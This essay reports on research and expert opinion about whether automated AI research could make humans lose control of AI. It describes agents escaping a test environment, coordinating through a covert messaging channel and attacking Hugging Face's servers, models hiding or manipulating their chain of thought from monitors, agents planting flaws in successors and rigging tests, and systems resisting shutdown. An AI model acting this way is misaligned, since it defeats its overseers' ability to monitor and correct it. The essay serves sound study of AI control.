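Company researchers attribute their confidence to experience. One former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and all the arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false". Company researchers also discuss self-improving AI at work, and their managers encourage it. One PhD student said that a university researcher who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism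 is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise appear not to know enough.

Sceptics attributed the companies' confidence to their dependence on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies, so some of the agreement inside a company reflects whom it hires.

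Events since the interviews partly support both sides. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, roughly as believers in incremental progress would have predicted. But the main obstacle the academics saw was judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and OpenAI's staff still do almost all of that themselves.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether such systems will exist, and only indirectly about whether humans would keep control of them. The interviewees who worried least about automated research were mostly academics, often because they expected technical limits to prevent it. If those limits turn out to be weaker than they think, their lack of concern is no reason to expect humans to keep control.

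Some interviewees' comments suggest that attitudes may differ between countries. A professor from China said that when he brings up an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people don't believe it is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications that make money. Interviewees with European backgrounds described similar scepticism in Europe. These are individual impressions, and Field and his co-authors call them speculative.

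### What interviewees expected companies to do with research models

If companies keep their best research models to themselves, outsiders can't see how well people are controlling them. A nonprofit researcher in the study called this "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. The study's chart gives a lower figure. It covers the 20 people who gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company. The study doesn't explain the difference. People with mixed views might well agree with the abstract's looser wording, but adding all six to the ten still makes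 only 16. The chart is the safer source because its categories are explicit.

Interviewees who expected secrecy usually pointed to competition, a reason found in 12 transcripts, since selling a model that speeds up research would also speed up rivals' research. Ten transcripts mention the shortage of computing power, which forces a company to divide its chips between serving customers and running its own experiments. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six transcripts mention the risk that valuable or dangerous abilities would spread, for example if competitors trained cheaper models on the model's outputs.

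Money was also the main argument on the other side, again in ten transcripts. A startup founder said that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing revenue. The possibility that governments would step in came up in seven transcripts, and one company researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid them". In three, interviewees doubted that companies could keep the secret for long, because employees change jobs and spies steal information.

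A year later, companies were doing some of each. The Star's *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for similar reasons. The interviewees had talked more about competition and computing power than about security. Security may not have been the only reason, since it is the one a company would most like to give in public.

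### Red lines and transparency

Field and his co-authors defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. They asked some interviewees about a possible treaty that would ban AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves.

The interviewees were split on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. A forecasting researcher said that a precise threshold, such as a test score, gradually stops matching the danger it is meant to measure, while a vague one is hard to enforce. A company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that developers were obeying the rules. Timing was also a problem, because a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. One former company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor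 but the most trustworthy", still saw some value in them.

Critics of red lines often preferred transparency, meaning compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside insight into the models it uses internally. According to the abstract, "almost all" interviewees favoured such measures, but the body of the paper reports only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Both could be true, because a person can want transparency and red lines. However, the paper gives no count for "almost all", and five is too few to show what most of the 25 interviewees would choose.

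### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Ten months after the interviews, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development.

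The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't mention extinction. A researcher could therefore sign without believing that loss of control is likely. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, explained his support by writing that a change of pace "may be needed" and would be hard to coordinate, so preparing the option was "obviously good". His statement contains no estimate of the risk.

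A joint statement by AI insiders asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures at publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). thezvi counted 1,224 by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave 1,324. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which Fortune (2026) called striking for companies that are normally fierce competitors.

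The signatories were still a small minority of their companies' staff. A count quoted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals include lawyers and sales staff, and the signatories include recruiters and an account executive, so the percentages don't show what share of researchers signed. The 96% who hadn't signed were not necessarily opposed, because the count dates from the day the letter came out, when many employees may not have decided or even heard of it.

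Many signers saw some risk in signing. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, nearly a quarter, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed under his own name. Employees at companies whose leaders hadn't endorsed the letter had more reason to be careful.

The 70 signatories who left public comments on the letter hold many different views. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years.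 Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted someone to plan it properly.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised this vagueness. He thought the sentence about control was solid but accused the letter's writers of playing down the danger elsewhere, for instance by referring to "emerging risks" without naming extinction. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and sensible, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The letter is evidence that more than a thousand people at these companies, including several who lead the research, think it is a real possibility that systems will get beyond human control, but it doesn't show how likely they think this is.

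### Statements about losing control

Of the individual statements made in 2026, Paul Christiano's comes closest to the strict definition of loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He includes both severity and permanence but gives no probability. The headline presents his statement as support for a warning about extinction, although the quoted words don't mention deaths.

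Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the most detailed statement in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that OpenAI's internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.

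He is concerned first about generalisation, the way a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Smarter systems work on more abstract problems in settings less and less like their training, and developers have no good theory for predicting how the systems will behave there, so they have to observe the behaviour instead. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. If training rewards only the results and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

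Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He doesn't consider these problems insurmountable, and hopes to combine the written reasoning with monitoring of activity inside the network. He also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

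Despite all this, Pachocki doesn't want OpenAI to stop. He is directing its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and he thinks the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He also promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but argues that broader measures are needed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that no single lab felt able to slow down alone. Pachocki's promise goes further, but he doesn't say what would trigger it.

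Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March that deploying models that "could evade human control" is unacceptable and that such models are "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was warning about the next systems; the report he chairs found that the systems deployed today can't take control of humanity.

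Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September. In an interview for NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, he said that systems are improving quickly while "we don't yet know how to safely control them", and that nobody knows whether researchers will solve the problem in time if the race continues. He was expressing uncertainty, which is weaker than predicting that people will lose control. He was also fairly hopeful that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack would make agreements between American companies easier.

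### Estimates of extinction

Extinction is only one way a loss of control could end, and the best-known estimate of its likelihood is Geoffrey Hinton's. In September 2026 Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem "an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". His 10% is best understood as meaning that he doesn't consider the risk negligible.

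Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, reports a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton said that once AI systems are better than people, there may be little point in trying to take control back from them, "and we'll be sunk". In the same talk he called publishing the weights of large models "crazy" because criminals would adapt them for cyberattacks, which is a worry about misuse rather than loss of control.

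Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a higher figure than Hinton, writing publicly after Coxon resigned that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers today's chatbots a low extinction risk but worries about superintelligence that arises from self-improvement. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning such a system. His estimate and Hinton's are both above the median estimate for the next 100 years in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though theirs cover a shorter period and leave out disempowerment.

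Coxon's most widely quoted sentence is about other people's views. According to International Business Times, he wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives express more fear in private than in public. Hubinger said this was true of him, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an Anthropic employee is, the more concerned they are. But "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and no one has published a poll of the companies' staff showing which is typical.

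Published estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which might leave many survivors. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on somebody building superhuman AI, whereas Hinton's estimate covers the next ten years whatever anyone builds, so International Business Times is wrong to treat these figures as "different numbers on the same claim".

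### What speakers stand to gain or lose

Some critics suspect that company researchers issue warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, and a few interviewees in Field's study had similar suspicions about company forecasts. Pachocki's essay does present OpenAI as close to a historic breakthrough, and it calls for compulsory safety standards that would also bind competitors. But his admission that nobody can monitor these systems well enough is unlikely to help sell them, especially in a month when, as NPR reports, more than 15 American states were investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack. The admission is more credible than his praise for Astra's alignment, because the praise helps the company and outsiders can't easily check it.

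People who leave their companies can speak more freely. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without thinking about the effect on his employer, though he said Google had acted "very responsibly". But he no longer sees unreleased systems from the inside. Coxon had seen them until that week and gave up his job, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt but doesn't show that he forecasts well. Hubinger still works for the company whose plans he calls incomplete, so he probably risks more by saying so than an outsider would.

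Employees have also had legal reasons to stay quiet. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except their own companies. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. If such agreements still discourage people from speaking, public statements will understate how worried employees are.

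Anonymous conversations remove some of these pressures, but they also reveal motives that make researchers' expectations harder to interpret. Qureshi describes a series of long, off-the-record interviews in which researchers at frontier labs acknowledged the risks of the technology they were continuing to build. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some thought the technology was inevitable, and others believed they were creating a worthy successor to the human race. A researcher in that last group might expect people to lose control and not consider it a disaster, so a question about "extremely bad" outcomes would not capture that expectation.

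### Researchers who are less worried

Researchers who think the danger is remote have less reason to write essays about it, resign or sign letters, so the public record probably makes the field look more alarmed than it is. In the University College London survey, by contrast, very few researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most prominent of them. He dismisses percentages for extinction as gut feelings. Hinton agrees, but this doesn't settle their dispute, because a low number is then as much of a guess as a high one. LeCun's more substantial argument, as Buntz summarized it in 2024, was that AI systems were still far from human-level intelligence or common-sense reasoning. If so, losing control to an automated scientist would be a distant problem, but the argument leaves open what would happen once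 machines did reach that level. Buntz's summary also predates the agents that now do research tasks lasting several hours. These agents need less help than LeCun's description would suggest, even if they still lack a scientist's judgement.

Other researchers expect these systems to arrive but doubt that the change will be dramatic. One company researcher in Field's study thought AI might automate AI research and that this would be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would only have blocked useful progress. Another expected the change to be gradual, with no single day when somebody gets self-improvement working. If that is right, developers will have time to notice that they are losing control and respond, provided they can still see what their systems are doing.

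Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google that works on oversight, is confident that, given time, people could build oversight that keeps working on systems more capable than themselves. In his comment on the letter, he called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time before it is robust. Soares also wants more time, but he disagrees that people could use it to build such oversight, and he thinks security measures will be futile once self-improvement really starts.

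## Why research ability might weaken human control, and why it might not

Automating AI research could leave people less time to build the kind of oversight that Kenton has in mind. Chan and colleagues argue that it could also weaken the oversight people already have. Written out step by step, their argument has six premises:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and perhaps eventually all of it.
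2. People who no longer do the research have fewer occasions to notice faults, and they gradually lose the expertise to recognise and fix them.
3. Developers come to rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, although nobody can yet verify that the overseers are reliable.
4. At least one of the systems doing the research is misaligned.
5. Because oversight is weak, that system shapes its successors to suit its own aims, or acts outside the environment its developers meant it to stay in.
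6. People can't undo this, or can do so only at enormous cost.

If all six premises are true, people have lost control in the strict sense. Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years, but they say only that the later steps could happen, not that they are likely. The six premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. But the more systems a company runs, the more likely it is that at least one is misaligned, and people could also lose control in other ways.

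### What people have observed and what is conjecture

Developers have already handed much of their research to AI systems. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, though none of the work was fully autonomous. Full automation is still a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that more participation by AI doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier, and that a better component doesn't necessarily make a system a better researcher.

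People also have fewer chances to notice errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI, so they no longer come across errors while writing code. It seems plausible that they will lose expertise too, but nobody has published a measurement of this. The paper proposes indicators that companies could track, partly because so little is known about how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

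Developers would come to rely on AI overseers because AI researchers could produce far more work than people could review. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If a day of research takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's models. Even at the low end of two million, a company with 2,000 human researchers would have a thousand AI researchers per person, and each person would have less than 30 seconds a day to review each AI researcher's work.

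Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, concludes that human attention is too scarce, so people will depend on reports that AI systems write about their own work. Chan and colleagues point out that the problem of using AI systems reliably as overseers is still unsolved. Pachocki describes written reasoning becoming a less dependable guide, which suggests that part of the problem is getting harder. Whether the problem will still be unsolved when AI systems do most of the research is conjecture.

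Developers have seen misaligned behaviour in existing systems, but a system that pursued a hidden aim over many months of research would be new. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. Developers may specify a goal that a system can satisfy in a way they never intended, much as people find loopholes in laws. Or they may specify the goal well, and the system may still learn a different one that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but not afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so even a harmless-looking goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown. Bengio and his co-authors call the likelihood of a resulting catastrophe unknown, and argue for caution because of how bad it would be.

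OpenAI's agents have already acted outside their intended environment by breaking into Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues give no example of a system deliberately shaping its successors, but the opportunity exists, because OpenAI reports that it uses agents to help train, evaluate and secure future models. A misaligned agent could plant a flaw in a successor and also influence the tests meant to find it. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single misaligned system could corrupt every system that came after it.

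To do this deliberately, though, the agent would have to know how to give another model a lasting aim, which its developers don't yet know how to do reliably. An agent good enough at AI research might work it out before they do. Even without that knowledge, it might do serious damage, for example by failing to report a flaw it had noticed.

Nobody has yet seen an AI system escape in a way that people couldn't undo, but Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running on machines their developers don't own and form networks that are hard to contain.

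### The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

An intelligence explosion would give people less time to prevent any of the six premises from coming true, though it is not one of them itself. Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone, because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more research and do it faster, as a larger workforce would, and so build still better AI systems.

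Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, r, measure whether a growing workforce can make up for this. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that r is 1 if doubling the research input makes software twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes software four times as efficient. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the additional researchers more than make up for the harder problems, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

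In their supplement, Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality A with a formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much adding labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, E is proportional to the level of software, A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

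A worked example is easier if λ is 1, so that β is 1/r. Let S be software quality, starting at 1, and let g be its growth rate per year at the start. By "pace" I mean the percentage growth rate, not the absolute gain per year:

pace = g × S^(1 − 1/r)

Since S itself grows at this pace, 1/pace falls steadily with time t:

1/pace = 1/g − (1 − 1/r) × t

Setting the pace to 10g gives the time it takes to rise tenfold:

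t = 0.9 / ((1 − 1/r) × g) years

If software would improve sixfold in a year at the starting pace, g is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. With r at 1.5 the pace rises tenfold after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace then takes about five weeks. Other values of r give very different results:

| r | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Halves after about 2.2 years |
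| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Rises tenfold after about 3 years |
| 1.5 | Rises tenfold after about 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | Rises tenfold after about 1.1 years |

With r at 1.5, the formula can't hold indefinitely, because the pace would become infinite only two months after it had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress reaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

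Their own calculation gives 17 months. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so the ratio of the two, r, is about 1.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but in practice researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the data can at least give a reasonable estimate of r. With the same r and a λ of 1, the simpler formula gives about 1.8 years, so the doubt about λ doesn't change the estimate much.

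Doubts about r matter more. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1. They measured research input by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique used in language models that was inspired by work on computer vision. They measured output by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to the same performance, and had only an average growth rate for each field. The formula was also made for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

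### Why speed alone doesn't mean losing control

The value of r shows how fast software improves, but not what the improved systems will aim at or whether anyone will be able to correct them. People could stay in control throughout an intelligence explosion if oversight improved as fast as the systems, but could lose control even during slow progress if the systems deceived their overseers. Chan and colleagues also warn that, even if people keep control, a government or company whose obedient systems were far ahead of everyone else's could escape the checks that other institutions now place on it.

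Rapid AI progress makes control harder because people need time to understand a system, test it and agree on what to do. Ord expects automated research to speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, debate inside companies or society's response. Larger jumps in capability between models would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

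A company could fall behind in understanding what it had built even without an intelligence explosion. In Ord's example, AI research runs ten times as fast as it would with human researchers and never accelerates further, but people would still face a decade's worth of progress every year. An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either, because r mainly determines what happens in the long run. Replacing a few thousand researchers with millions could cause a large jump in speed before progress slowed.

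### Compute, data and slow experiments

Many sceptics expect bottlenecks to stop an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power (compute) to run experiments, and AI systems can't create more chips by writing better software. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what determines research output at OpenAI, and people for about one third. As a rough correction, they conclude that r should be cut to a third of its value if only the number of researchers grows. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades. Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected estimates to reach a tenfold pace within about a year and a half, assuming that no other bottleneck emerges.

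Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025, without counting papers. Their inputs give an r of about 0.96 even before the correction. This method leaves out outside researchers whose ideas OpenAI uses. Counting them would probably raise r, because research outside the big companies has grown more slowly.

Whether software alone can cause an intelligence explosion depends on how much compute useful experiments need. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that it can't. Josephson supports this view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reporting that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and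 AI systems might get better at this.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* offers another reply, that more efficient software lets experiments run faster and with less compute. The benefit is limited, because the same efficiency gains let developers train larger models. If experiments have to grow with those models, each one will still take the same share of the available compute.

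Even a strong compute bottleneck might allow a dangerous speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which compute and researchers can only partly replace each other. Under one setting of that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting a year's progress into about 12 days.

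Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. Nobody knows how well this works when answers can't be checked quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore consider that AI systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other work. People would keep an advantage over such narrow systems in everything else. But breaking into computers also gives quick feedback, so even narrow systems could learn it, and a system trying to escape its developer would need that skill.

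Training runs are the main slow experiment and can last three months or more. Ord shows mathematically how such delays could limit progress. If each generation of AI researchers halved the time needed to build the next, starting from two years, the generations would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. But if every generation took at least some minimum time, say a week, only finitely many would fit into any finite period, and progress couldn't become infinite however much each one added. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Progress would then speed up for a while, settle at a high but steady growth rate and finally level off.

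Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far this can go. Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such tasks needn't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. The feedback loop here is broader than the software one because research in different sectors feeds into the others and higher output pays for more research.

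A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues supports the sceptics for now. It suggests that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for AI to keep accelerating its own progress without more people or compute, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt the shortest timetables but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control, because staff who have stopped doing research don't regain their knowledge of it when it slows down.

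### Gradual and visible change

Some researchers expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that in a few years AI will reliably do many things it could once do only occasionally, but won't be intelligent enough to transform whole fields. If progress is this gradual, developers will see weaker versions of each problem before they face the strong one. For example, the attack on Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's security while OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

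Gradual change may be hard to notice. Outsiders see little of it while companies keep their best research systems internal, and insiders may have trouble interpreting what they see. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but it would never reach infinity if it continued this way. The measurements are also rough, and near the threshold small errors would completely change the forecast. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which could show how close those times are to the minimum.

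People can also lose control passively, even when they can see every step. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) describes a scenario in which people debate whether AI should give medical advice or run companies while it already does both. By the time most people want to stop, no institution can manage without the systems. The essay is mainly about AI that anyone can download, and its scenario isn't evidence that this will happen. But the same could happen in a research company if staff approved slightly larger pieces of automated work each month, because no single step might look reckless.

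I find the case for gradual change a convincing reason to expect warnings, but a weaker reason to expect companies to act on them, because each small step saves work immediately and the loss of understanding shows up only later.

### AI systems that do safety research and oversight

Automated researchers could work on control as well as capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to inspect than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no employee would accept. AI systems could also help build better monitoring tools and might eventually make fewer mistakes than people.

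But automation also gives researchers more to check. Agents run more experiments, and their results may use mathematics that no one on the staff knows. Each decision to train a new model also matters more when progress is faster. Researchers may spend the time they save on improving capabilities instead of checking the agents' work. Companies may also choose not to oversee their systems even when they can, because oversight takes time and money.

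Safety is also harder to measure than capability. A model that gets better at programming writes more programs that work, but one that seems more honest may only have become better at hiding its dishonesty. An automated researcher trained to raise a safety score could therefore raise the score without making anything safer. Developers would also have to trust the automated researcher before they could use its work to judge which systems are trustworthy.

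This circularity is only partial, because people can check some results without trusting whoever produced them. Examples are a proof, or a monitoring tool that catches faults deliberately planted to test it. The share of safety research that people can check this way may matter more for control than the value of r. If it is most of the research, automated researchers could strengthen oversight nearly as fast as they strengthen AI. If people have to take a large part of the research on trust, automating more of it could mainly make them overconfident.

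### Systems that predict and explain without acting

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose getting scientific help from a system with no goals of its own, which they call "Scientist AI". Today's agents learn to imitate people, please them or complete tasks, whereas a Scientist AI would learn only to explain what it observes and estimate how likely its explanations are. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To estimate whether a drug will work, for example, it would combine the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that fit the evidence better. The system could also help choose experiments by predicting what each one would reveal.

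Such a system could still influence the world through its answers. A forecast that one candidate will win an election might help that candidate win. To prevent this, Bengio and his co-authors would have the system answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on events. The single best solution to its training would be the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring it closer to the truth. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

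They see three uses for a Scientist AI. Human scientists could use it to speed up their work, and developers could use it to build more intelligent systems more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

If the proposal worked, the system people relied on would have no aim that could lead it to deceive them, though people would still do less of the research and understand less of it. But in 2025 this was still a research plan, and its safety depends on showing that a very capable predictor has not developed hidden goals during training. Developers would have to verify that in a system they might not understand, which is the same difficulty they have with AI overseers.

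The plan also depends on developers being willing to let people carry out the actions. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that runs experiments itself, and a company that waits for its staff to run each one would work more slowly than a competitor that doesn't. Bengio and his co-authors expect some developers to build agents anyway, so they rely heavily on the guardrail. It is fairly easy to judge an agent's proposal to email a stranger, but much harder to judge a small change to training data that could alter a successor's behaviour months later. A guardrail would need reliable probabilities for the harder cases, and there is little past experience to learn them from.

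### Research ability in other sciences

Most other sciences don't threaten control in the same way, because a drug or a better battery can't pass a system's misalignment on to a successor. People can also test the results without trusting the system, since a drug that doesn't work will fail in a trial however convincing the system's report is. These trials are slow, which gives people time to catch up.

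The greater danger comes from the technologies that such research produces. Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Giving users better control of AI systems does not stop someone from using an obedient system to design a pathogen.

Research on computing and security may weaken human control more than research in other fields. AI that designs better chips helps developers build more capable AI, which can then design still better chips. This loop is slower than the one in which AI writes better software for AI. Advances in robotics could automate chip production as well. In security research, a system that can find unknown weaknesses in software can use them to get out of the environment it is meant to stay in.

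The distinction between sciences may also matter less in practice. A company that wants an automated biologist will probably use a general model that can also write code and run experiments on other models, rather than train a biologist from scratch. Even while working on proteins, such a model would have the abilities that make AI research a risk to human control, so the developer would have to oversee it for what it can do as well as for what it has been asked to do.

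## What tests and incidents with existing systems show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that test whether a model can use a particular weakness in a program to break into it and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it gives customers to measure the models' full capabilities. Although their assignment was narrow, the agents left their isolated environment, which is one of the steps by which research systems might escape human control.

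### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from an investigation by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. That investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

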